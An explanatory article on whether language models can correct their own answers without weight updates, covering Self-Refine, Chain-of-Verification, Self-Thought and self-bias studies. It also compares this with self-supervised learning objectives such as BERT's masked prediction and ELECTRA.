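# Self-correction in language models without weight updates, and whether it is self-supervised learning

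## What counts as self-correction without weight updates

Self-correction means that a language model revises its own output while it is in use. For example, a model answers a user's question, and a second instruction tells it to review the answer and write a better one. The model's weights don't change between the two answers, and in the strictest version nobody tells it whether the first one was right. Self-correction takes more computing time but needs no new data or retraining, and researchers disagree about how often it helps. It can be compared to self-supervised learning, which takes its training targets from unlabelled data, because no outside person supplies the right answer in either case.

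### Tokens, weights and context

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far, called the context. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To generate text, a program samples one token from this distribution, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. If "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick less probable tokens. The process repeats until the model generates a marker that ends the response.

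So the same question can get different answers on different runs. Whatever a model has generated becomes part of its input, just like the user's words.

A large neural network computes the probabilities, and its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. The open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Later stages train the model on instructions with sample responses, human preferences between pairs of responses, and problems whose answers a program can check.

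Inference, the use of a trained model to generate text, does not change the model's weights. A prompt can still change how the model behaves. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, the model often learns the task from them, which researchers call in-context learning. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, only the context and the network's temporary internal values change, and whatever the model learned is lost when the conversation ends.

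*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a transcript of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correcting its own answer to a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Christina invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not turn up. Each bag costs $2, so the correct total is 16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24. The model first subtracted the four absent guests, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave 9 bags and $18. The model then received a standard instruction to review its answer and find problems. Its critique recalculated the total as 12 bags and $24, and it gave $24 again after a final instruction to improve the answer.

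By that last step, the context held the problem, the $18 answer, the critique and the instructions as a single text, and the same weights had produced everything the model had written. The critique wrongly locates the error in the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem supplies, but its sum is still correct.

The same procedure can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it again calculated the correct daily cost of $2.50, but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50. Apart from the instruction's hint that there were problems to find, nothing in either context indicated whether the first answer was right.

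### Intrinsic self-correction and outside help

Huang and colleagues call this setting intrinsic self-correction. The model tries to correct its first response without human or other external feedback. It judges and revises the response itself, using only the task and the text it has already generated.

External feedback can come from people, other models, tools or stores of knowledge. A programmer can run the code that a model wrote and paste the error message into the context. A search engine can return a page that contradicts a claim. The weights stay fixed here too, so the transcript may look much the same, but the model has received new information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) also separates self-correction with external feedback from self-correction without it, because a gain made with outside feedback does not necessarily show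 that a model can find its own mistakes.

Oracle labels are a less visible kind of help. An oracle label is the known correct answer, and some experiments use it to decide when to stop revising, so the model tries again only if its current answer is wrong. The label doesn't have to appear in the context, so each exchange looks like intrinsic self-correction. But using the label protects every correct answer from revision, which is the most delicate part of self-correction. In the Terry example, the model would have kept its answer of $75. Huang and colleagues note that outside an experiment, anyone who already had the correct answer would have little reason to ask a model.

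### How the frameworks differ

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction more broadly, as any framework that uses language models to refine language models' responses during inference, with or without tools and outside knowledge. Within this definition, the survey separates several design choices that papers often leave unstated.

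A framework can use explicit feedback, as in the gift-bag example, where a separate written critique comes between the first answer and the second. It can also use direct refinement, in which the model receives the question and its answer and writes a new answer. Stav and colleagues use direct refinement for logic puzzles and word games. For harder reasoning questions they add a written critique, on the theory that it can reveal specific gaps. Direct refinement takes less compute, but it leaves no record of what the model treated as wrong.

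Self-correction methods also differ in timing. Post-hoc correction happens after the response is complete, while generation-time correction provides feedback on intermediate steps as the model reasons. Generation-time correction suits long calculations, where an early error invalidates the steps after it, but post-hoc correction fits a wider range of tasks.

In cross-model correction, a different model writes the feedback or the revision. Often this is a small model trained as a critic for a much larger one, and sometimes several models debate. Such systems may be useful, but they cannot show whether a model can improve its own answers.

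How the first answer is produced affects what an experiment can prove more than any other choice. Kamoi and colleagues ask whether that answer was the best possible, which requires the model to have had all the information available in the correction step. Several studies asked models to revise harmful responses into harmless ones, although the original prompt did not ask for harmless text. The revisions were better, but including that request in the first prompt might have helped as much. Classifying experiments by this test and by the source of the feedback gives four categories.

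| Category | What the revision step can use | First answer | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The task and the model's own text | Best possible | The model can correct itself unaided |
| Fair but asymmetric | Extra information that could not easily have improved the first answer, such as the result of running its code | Best possible | The model can correct itself with help |
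| Unfair | Information or instructions withheld from the first attempt, such as web search used only for checking | Weaker than necessary | At most, that the whole procedure beats other methods |
| Unrealistic | The known correct answer | Any | Nothing about practical use |

### Why voting is a different method

Self-consistency is often discussed alongside self-correction, and it also improves answers without changing the weights. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample several chains of reasoning for each question and keep the most common final answer. The method is based on the idea that correct chains, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent.

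The model generates each of those samples from the original question, without seeing the other samples or revising any answer. The method only selects among answers, so Kamoi and colleagues don't count it as self-correction. They add that it depends on the model already producing the right answer reasonably often. Voting can never return an answer that no sample contained, whereas revision could. Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers or multiple-choice letters better than essays.

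Voting is the natural alternative to self-correction because both run the model several times on one question. An answer, a critique and a revision take three runs, so Huang and colleagues argue that self-correction should be compared with a vote over the same number of responses. They also consider debate among copies of one model closer to voting than to correction.

### Fixed weights and earlier training

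"Without weight updates" describes inference, so a model that meets this condition may still have been trained earlier to correct itself. The literature often conflates the absence of weight updates during inference with the absence of such training. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), for instance, combines the two when it describes intrinsic self-correction as working without "external signals or additional training".

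Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI on human-written critiques and revisions of summaries, then had the models criticise and refine their own summaries. The weights did not change during revision, but the models had already learned from people how to revise. Kamoi and colleagues therefore count such fine-tuning as a form of external information, along with tools and search.

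Reasoning models raise the same issue on a larger scale. Developers train them to write a long chain of thought before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. It did this with fixed weights and no instruction to review anything, but it had learned to do so in training. Stav and colleagues suggest that a model that already corrects itself this way may gain less from a separate round of review.

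Self-training does not count, because it updates the model's weights using the model's own answers, even if no human labels anything. It is hard to establish that any chat model has had no earlier training in self-correction, since all of them have been through several stages of training and developers disclose little about the data.

### Why the right answer did not come first

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can recognise the right answer did not give it to begin with, and they treat this as the central paradox of self-correction. Saunders and colleagues had raised it the year before, noting that a model which understands a flaw could perhaps have avoided it.

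Sampling partly explains how a model can correct its own answer without a weight update. The first answer is one sample, so a model that solves a problem 70% of the time can still get it wrong. The critique also starts from a different input, because the context now includes a complete candidate answer. But this only explains why a second answer might differ from the first. Revision helps on balance only if the model is better at judging whether its first answer is right than it was at getting that answer right.

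Saunders and colleagues state the usual hypothesis about the source of that asymmetry: "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." They compare it to the theory of computation, where some problems appear hard to solve although a proposed solution is quick to check. The classic case is satisfiability, one of the tasks that Stav and colleagues use, which requires choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Thirty variables allow more than a billion combinations, but checking any one takes a single pass through the clauses. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning in general, on the grounds that producing a solution means finding a whole chain of consistent deductions, while checking means testing a chain that already exists.

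*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the difference the generation-verification gap and distinguishes three kinds. Satisfiability is an example of the computational kind. The factual kind resembles the human difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A model can answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" with a yes or no, but it must produce the name to answer "What is the capital of France?" The aesthetic kind is the ability to prefer writing better than one's own, and it is the hardest to measure.

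*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) formally defines a positive gap as Acc_ver(θ, n) > Acc_gen(θ). Acc_ver(θ, n) is how often a selection rule picks the correct answer from n samples by a model with weights θ, and Acc_gen(θ) is the accuracy of a single sample. Majority voting counts as a selection rule, so a positive gap can appear even if the model has never inspected an answer. Such a gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model can criticise its own work.

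Even in theory, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows. For example, anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that differ in structure, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ can be much harder. When only one answer is correct, checking has the advantage again, because a reliable solver can check a candidate by solving the problem and comparing. A language model is not a reliable solver, so if it checks by solving the problem again, it may repeat its mistake and accept the wrong answer.

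## How self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data

In supervised learning, people label the training examples. For example, someone labels a photograph "dog", and the model learns to produce that word. In self-supervised learning, the model also learns to produce right answers, but a program derives them from unlabelled data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines self-supervised learning as training a neural network with signals derived from the data itself instead of from human annotations.

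The target of a training example is its right answer. If a program hides a word in a sentence, the hidden word can be the target. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for images, in which the program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the model has to predict the angle. Predicting the angle is rarely useful in itself. Researchers hope that the model will learn what the photographs show and which way up such things usually are, and that this knowledge will carry over to more useful tasks. They call such an exercise a pretext task.

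Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, define the procedure formally. A process P takes the raw data and produces pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ), where xᵢ is the input, possibly altered, and zᵢ is the target. Training then looks for the weights that minimise the total loss:

θ* = arg min over θ, γ of Σᵢ L(k_γ(h_θ(xᵢ)), zᵢ)

Here h_θ is the main body of the network, which turns the input into an internal representation, and k_γ is an output module that turns the representation into a prediction. The loss L grows as the prediction gets further from the target. After training, developers discard k_γ and reuse the weights θ* for other tasks. *Materials science in the era of large language models* (2024) describes self-supervised learning as ordinary supervised training with the human label y replaced by a transformation of the input, y = f(x).

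### Where the definitions differ

Most surveys treat self-supervised learning as a kind of unsupervised learning, the older term for learning without labels. Ericsson and colleagues call it a special case, and *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls it a subset. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues called their two training tasks "unsupervised", although both are now standard examples of self-supervision. In Meta AI's essay *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra reject the older term. They argue that it wrongly suggests learning with no supervision at all, when self-supervised methods use far more feedback than standard supervised or reinforcement learning.

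The dispute is largely about a word, since both sides agree that nobody labels the examples and that the model still has targets. Lao (2026), in *Position*, classifies self-supervised learning as unsupervised but separates it from classical methods such as k-means, which sorts data points into clusters, because self-supervised learning explicitly constructs a training signal. Lao also warns that learning without labels can still involve human supervision. A photographer who centres an object in the frame and a curator who keeps the picture both influence what the model learns. In text, the writer does too, by choosing the word that the program hides.

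A more important difference between definitions is whether somebody has to design a pretext task. Ericsson and colleagues treat this as the defining feature of a self-supervised method. The definitions disagree about autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a compact representation and then reconstruct the input from it. The target is the input itself, so nobody has to hide or rotate anything. Gui and colleagues accept autoencoders because their definition only requires targets to come from the data, while Ericsson and colleagues class them as conventional unsupervised learning. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) contrasts self-supervised learning with autoencoders in its introduction, but later lists autoencoder training among the origins of self-supervised learning. It also reports that the field moved on because representations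 transferred better when the network had to restore a missing part of its input. Gui and colleagues mention an even broader usage, which covers any method without human labels and so makes "self-supervised" and "unsupervised" synonyms.

The term "pseudo-label" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Ericsson and colleagues use it for any target that a program derives from the data, such as a rotation angle or a hidden word. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used it for a model's own best guess. Lee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, the program treated the digit that the network rated most probable as the true label, and recalculated this label at every weight update. The unlabelled images had no influence on training at first, and Lee gradually increased their influence. With 100 labelled images,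 this method reduced the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%.

A hidden word stays the same whatever the model predicts, but a pseudo-label in Lee's sense depends on the model's weights, so a wrong guess becomes a wrong target. Xiao and Zhu make a similar distinction between self-supervised learning and self-training, in which a classifier built from a little labelled data labels the rest. They see a likeness between the two, but point out that self-supervised pretraining on text doesn't rely on an initial model to assign the labels. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) calls the two approaches completely different despite their similar names.

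That distinction is harder to maintain in work on images. Balestriero and colleagues include Lee's method in their history of self-supervised learning. They also describe deep clustering, in which a program groups images by the network's current representations, trains the network to predict the groups, then groups the images again. The targets in deep clustering depend on the model, even though the method uses no human labels at any stage.

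### Masked prediction, step by step

BERT is a language model from Google that produces representations of text for tasks such as classification and question answering. Devlin and colleagues wanted the representation of each word to draw on the words on both sides of it. They couldn't get this by training the model to predict every word from the full sentence, because the answer would already be in the input. So they hid some of the words, as in a fill-in-the-gap exercise. Training goes as follows:

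1. A program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. In a passage of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, that makes about 77.
2. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If it chooses "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model may receive "my dog is (blank)", "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.
3. The model reads the altered passage. At each chosen position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary of 30,000.
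4. The program computes the loss from the probabilities of the original tokens.
5. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the cycle starts again with new passages.

Xiao and Zhu write the loss as

L(θ) = −Σ_{i∈A} log p_θ(xᵢ | x̄)

where A is the set of chosen positions, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̄ is the altered passage. The other 85% of the tokens serve as context and add nothing to the loss. In its simplest form, the weight update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size.

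Suppose the program hides only the last word of "The early bird catches the worm". If the model gives "worm" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If an update raises that probability to 0.8, the loss drops to −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61, and only a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. A real update usually changes a probability by much less than this, but Devlin and colleagues ran a million updates, each on a batch of 256 passages.

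BERT's other training task shows that a target doesn't have to be a piece of hidden text. The model received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. Half the time it did, and otherwise the program had picked the second passage at random. The final model was right 97% to 98% of the time. No person labelled the pairs, because the way the program chose the second passage determined the label.

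### Next-token prediction

Most current language models learn by next-token prediction, which OpenAI's first GPT model used in 2018. The loss adds up a term for each token, given the ones before it:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ₊₁ | x₀, …, xᵢ)

Xiao and Zhu describe next-token prediction as a special case of masking in which the program hides everything to the right of the current position. In the earlier "So long and thanks for" example, the loss would be 0.82 if the training text continued with "all" (probability 0.44) and 1.11 if it continued with "the" (0.33). Nearly every token becomes a target, so a 512-token passage yields 511 predictions, compared with about 77 for BERT.

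Minimising this loss is mathematically the same as maximising the probability the model gives the training text. Ericsson and colleagues distinguish self-supervision, which predicts one part of the data from another, from generative modelling, which estimates how probable the data are. Next-token prediction fits both descriptions. It is also not much of a pretext task, since producing the next token is what the finished model does. Xiao and Zhu still include it among self-supervised tasks, and it fits their looser definition easily.

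During this kind of pretraining, the context in the formula, x₀ to xᵢ, always comes from the training text, even where the model would have predicted a different token. When generating text, the model reads its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. This pretraining therefore gives it no direct practice at recovering from its own errors.

### Restoring and detecting corrupted text

BERT's random replacements give the model some practice at correcting errors, though not its own errors. If the input is "my dog is apple" and "apple" is in a chosen position, the model has to recover "hairy" from the rest of the passage. Among the chosen positions that still show a word, about half show the original and half a random substitute, so the model can't succeed by always copying the word or always changing it. Devlin and colleagues introduced this mixture because the mask symbol never appears when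 people adapt the model to a task. They explain that nothing in the input marks the replaced words, so the model has to maintain a representation of every word in its context. The random substitutes make up only 1.5% of all tokens.

LeCun and Misra class masked models as denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore a damaged input to its original form. Some denoising autoencoders damage the input more than masked models do. Xiao and Zhu describe BART, which must write out the whole original text from a version with words deleted, sentences shuffled, or a run of several words replaced by a single mask. In the last case, it must also work out how many words are missing.

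*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) makes error detection a training task. It trains two networks together. The generator, a small masked language model, fills masked positions with words sampled from its predictions. The discriminator reads the filled-in text and estimates, for every token, the probability D that it is the original. The loss is −log D for a token that matches the source text and −log(1 − D) for one that differs. Suppose the source text is "The early bird catches the worm" and the generator replaces "worm" with "mouse". If the discriminator gives "mouse" a 0.9 probability of being original, the loss on that word is 2.30, compared with 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

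This exercise is harder than spotting "apple" after "my dog is", because the generator tends to choose plausible words. It is also efficient, since every token contributes to the loss. A small ELECTRA model trained for four days on one graphics processor scored 79.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while a BERT model with the same size and training compute scored 75.1. Generators between a quarter and half the size of the discriminator gave the best results, and Clark and colleagues suspect that a stronger generator makes the task too difficult to learn from.

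The discriminator's labels record only whether a token matches the source text, so it isn't trained to detect false statements. If the generator produces the original word, Clark and colleagues label that word as real. Suppose a web page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the generator replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra". The label for "Canberra" is then "replaced", and the discriminator's loss is higher the more probability it gives to "Canberra" being original. Masked and next-token prediction have the same limitation, because on that page both favour "Sydney". The source text also determines the target when several words would be reasonable. In LeCun and Misra's example, "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna", either a lion or a cheetah would make sense as the chaser, but the loss favours whichever animal the writer chose.

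Models still learn many facts this way. If most pages that name Australia's capital get it right, a model lowers its total loss by giving "Canberra" the higher probability. But these objectives don't directly teach a model to judge whether its own fluent answer is true, because a new answer has no original for a program to compare it with. When GPT-3.5 wrongly changed Terry's yogurt bill from $75 to $37.50, no word looked out of place, and only redoing the sum would expose the mistake. Training text contains marked homework, published corrections and debates, so a model may pick up some checking skills from it. Those skills would come from what people wrote about errors, as the loss itself doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones.

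### A four-part test

Taken together, the definitions provide a test for whether a procedure is self-supervised learning. It has four parts.

| Part | In BERT's training | Which definitions require it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | Books and English Wikipedia | All of them, including the broad usage that Gui and colleagues report |
| A target computed from that data | The original tokens at the chosen positions | Xiao and Zhu, Ericsson and colleagues, Meta AI, and the narrower definition in Gui and colleagues; the broad usage does not |
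| A loss comparing prediction with target | Minus the log probability of each original token | Ericsson and colleagues explicitly; Xiao and Zhu in their formulas for each task |
| A weight update that outlasts the example | One update per batch, a million in all | Ericsson and colleagues through θ*; the others by defining a way of training a model |

None of these definitions lists a lasting update as a separate condition, probably because "learning" already implies one in this field. But the formal versions depend on it. Ericsson and colleagues' formula produces a set of weights, which developers carry over to new tasks, and *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes training as updating weights to reduce a loss. A model can perform the same fill-in task without an update, as when it checks an answer by recovering a hidden part of the question, or when a masked diffusion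 model writes by filling in blanks.

Autoencoders pass all four parts of the test, so it is more lenient than Ericsson and colleagues' demand for a pretext task. K-means fails because it has no separate target to predict. Lee's method fails if "unlabelled data" is read strictly, because it also trains on labelled digits. Deep clustering is harder to place because it has unlabelled images, a loss and lasting updates, but it uses the network's current weights to produce targets from the data. Balestriero and colleagues count it as self-supervised, while Xiao and Zhu's criterion for text would exclude it.

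## Prompting a model to draft, critique and revise

The simplest way to make a chat model revise its work is to ask it to critique its answer and then write a better one. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a repeatable procedure in which a single model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision. Many later methods change one part of this procedure.

### The Self-Refine loop

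Self-Refine uses three prompts: p_gen for the draft, p_fb for the feedback and p_refine for the revision. Let M be the model, x the task, and ‖ the joining of one piece of text to the next. The model starts with a draft:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

It then comments on the current draft, y_t, and rewrites it:

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

When the model writes feedback, its context holds only the feedback prompt, the task and the latest draft. When it revises, the context also holds every earlier draft and comment, which should make it less likely to repeat a mistake. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a stopping signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

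In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The draft, y₀, loops through the numbers and adds each to a running total. The feedback, fb₀, is that this is slow and that the function could use the formula n(n+1)/2 instead. The model then receives the task, the draft and the feedback in its context, and returns a one-line function, y₁, that uses the formula. For N = 1,000, both functions return 500,500, but the draft takes about a thousand additions and the revision only three operations.

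In its comment, the model identifies the part to change and suggests a replacement. It learns to do this from worked examples in the prompts. The feedback prompt contains drafts paired with good comments, and the revision prompt adds an improved version of each draft. These human-written examples are supervision, even though they change no weights, and Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on them. The examples also show the model what counts as a better output, which the first prompt may not have made clear.

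### What Self-Refine improved

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in early 2023, on seven tasks. GPT-4 improved most on tasks where quality was a matter of preference, and hardly at all in mathematics.

| Task | GPT-4's first output | After Self-Refine | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 | Judges' preference |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | Judges' preference |
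| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | Judges' preference |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Well-named variables, according to GPT-4 |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the concepts |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | Programs optimised |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | Problems solved |

The two dialogue scores add up to 100 for all three models, so they appear to be the two sides of one comparison between draft and revision, not a test score that tripled. GPT-4 also judged some tasks in place of humans. In a blind comparison, the researchers still clearly favored the refined reply, choosing it 48% of the time and the direct one 20%, with no preference in the rest. The gain on required concepts has held up less well, since Huang and colleagues later found that it disappeared with a clearer first prompt.

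In mathematics, the feedback usually failed to find any error. ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it had solved only 74.8% of the problems. Even if the other 6% of comments were all about wrong answers, the model must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. GPT-3.5 did not improve until the researchers used oracle labels so that it revised only wrong answers, which raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 68.9%.

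Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successful and 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. Of the failures, 61% came from feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, 33% from feedback that misidentified where the error was, and only 6% from a poor revision after good feedback. Even so, a third of the successful revisions followed feedback that was partly wrong, as in the gift-bag problem.

Specific feedback helped more on some tasks than on others. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback such as a request to improve the text, and 0 with none. In code optimisation the scores were closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Later rounds usually brought smaller gains. Averaged over the three models, the score for including the required concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds. Code optimisation gained 5 points in the first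 round and 0.9 in each of the next two.

Quality could also fall between rounds. Over four attempts at one acronym, the model rated its own versions 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, as they became easier, then harder, then easier to pronounce. For this task the program therefore returned the highest-rated version instead of the last one, which only works if the model's ratings are reliable.

### Direct revision and written principles

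A model can also revise its draft without writing a critique first. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches at Anthropic while developing a way to make a chat model less harmful. In their example of revision with a critique, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes a critique that mentions invasion of privacy and possible illegality. When prompted to rewrite the reply without such content, it advises against the plan.

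Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, to guide a model's critiques and revisions. For each request, the model critiqued and revised its response four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. A separate model trained on people's preferences scored the responses. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, but scores for helpfulness alone fell. Using more principles made no clear difference to harmlessness.

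Critiques helped small models but made little difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first replies. Perhaps the critique mattered less here than in sentiment reversal because the revision instruction already said what to remove. Comparing the revisions with the first replies is unfair by Kamoi and colleagues' test, because the first prompt did not ask for a harmless reply. Bai and colleagues then trained a model on the revisions, so only the revision stage works without weight updates.

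More recent work on direct revision looks at what happens if it simply continues. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They measured the change Δ_t between one version and the next as the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer version. With the model's default temperature, the average change closely followed

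Δ_t ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, leaving only small changes to punctuation and phrasing. At temperature 0, abstracts stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the final version above both the original and the first revision for all ten abstracts in a sample, and found no change in meaning. This is weak evidence that the revisions improved style, since it comes from ten abstracts and one AI judge. A text may still contain errors after the model stops editing it.

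### Separate questions for each fact

Factual errors need a different kind of check, since a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed at Meta, replaces the general critique with questions about individual facts:

1. The model writes a draft.
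2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

ChatGPT, for example, listed Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York. When asked where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list. The model had the right information but did not use it when writing the first list. Only about 17% of the names that Meta's Llama 65B gave in such lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

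The most important design choice is what the model can see in step 3. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers together with the draft still in its context, so it may repeat the draft's errors. The two-step version removes the draft before the model answers. The factored version also puts each question in a separate context, so one wrong answer can't influence another. The factor+revise version adds an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft.

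On biographies, an automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of Llama's original claims as supported. The share rose to 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version and 71.4% with factor+revise, which also cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the share by the number of facts gives roughly nine supported facts per biography both before and after factor+revise, so the method mostly removed false claims and added few true ones. On lists, the two-step version also removed mostly wrong names, but it lost a larger share of the right ones. Wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while right names fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

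Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question stated. But asking questions separately can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer unless it can consult outside documents.

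### Describing the task before revising

*Beyond Output Critique* replaces the critique with a description of the problem. In its method, Self-Thought, the model reads the task and its first answer, then fills in a template with the important values, the constraints and the general type of problem. It uses this template to write a new answer. The idea is that critiquing a bad solution tends to produce only superficial changes, while describing the task can lead to a different solution.

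One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved 38.8% of these puzzles at first and 87.8% after one round of Self-Thought, which corrected wrong answers on 51.0% of all the puzzles and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 2.0%. One round of Self-Refine corrected 11.2% and made 24.5% wrong, lowering accuracy from 38.8% to 25.5%. Across five kinds of problem, Self-Thought raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 30% to 54%.

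Stronger models gained less. Among reasoning models, o3-mini rose from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%. Some of the headline percentages are also based on very few problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-4o-mini solved six of 30 problems instead of two, which was reported as an improvement of almost 200%.

Such a template depends mostly on the problem, so a model could write one before its first attempt. Part of the gain may therefore come from better instructions for solving the problem and not from correction. To find out, researchers would need to compare templates written before and after the first attempt. The same paper also gives smaller models templates written by large ones, which makes that version of the method cross-model correction.

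### When author and critic share the same faults

All these methods rely on a model's judgement of work that the same weights produced. If the model misreads a sentence when it translates it, it may misread it again when it checks the translation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the resulting self-bias as the average gap between a model's score for its own output and the true score:

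Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for output i, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the expected value of that score, and θᵢ is the true score. A positive value means the model overrates its own output. The researchers tested six models on translation, writing sentences that include required concepts, and mathematics, with up to ten rounds of refinement. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major error took off 5, down to a minimum score of −25.

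In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. Its draft described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and a human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated", but did not correct "rats" to "mice" or fix the reversed medical history. The human score was again −11, while GPT-4's was a perfect 0.

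A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before refinement and after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the student's scores showed no measurable improvement in quality. By an automatic measure, the texts did become more fluent and easier to understand. The human ratings come from one person and one language pair, but the bias also grew in the other translations and tasks, which the researchers scored automatically.

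Part of this growth comes from selection. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so revisions the model overrated by chance were more likely to be kept than those it underrated by chance. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any revision when they had models pick the best of several independent translations. The bias of Meta's LLaMA2-7B rose from 8.75 with one sample to 20.9 with the best of 32 by its own scores.

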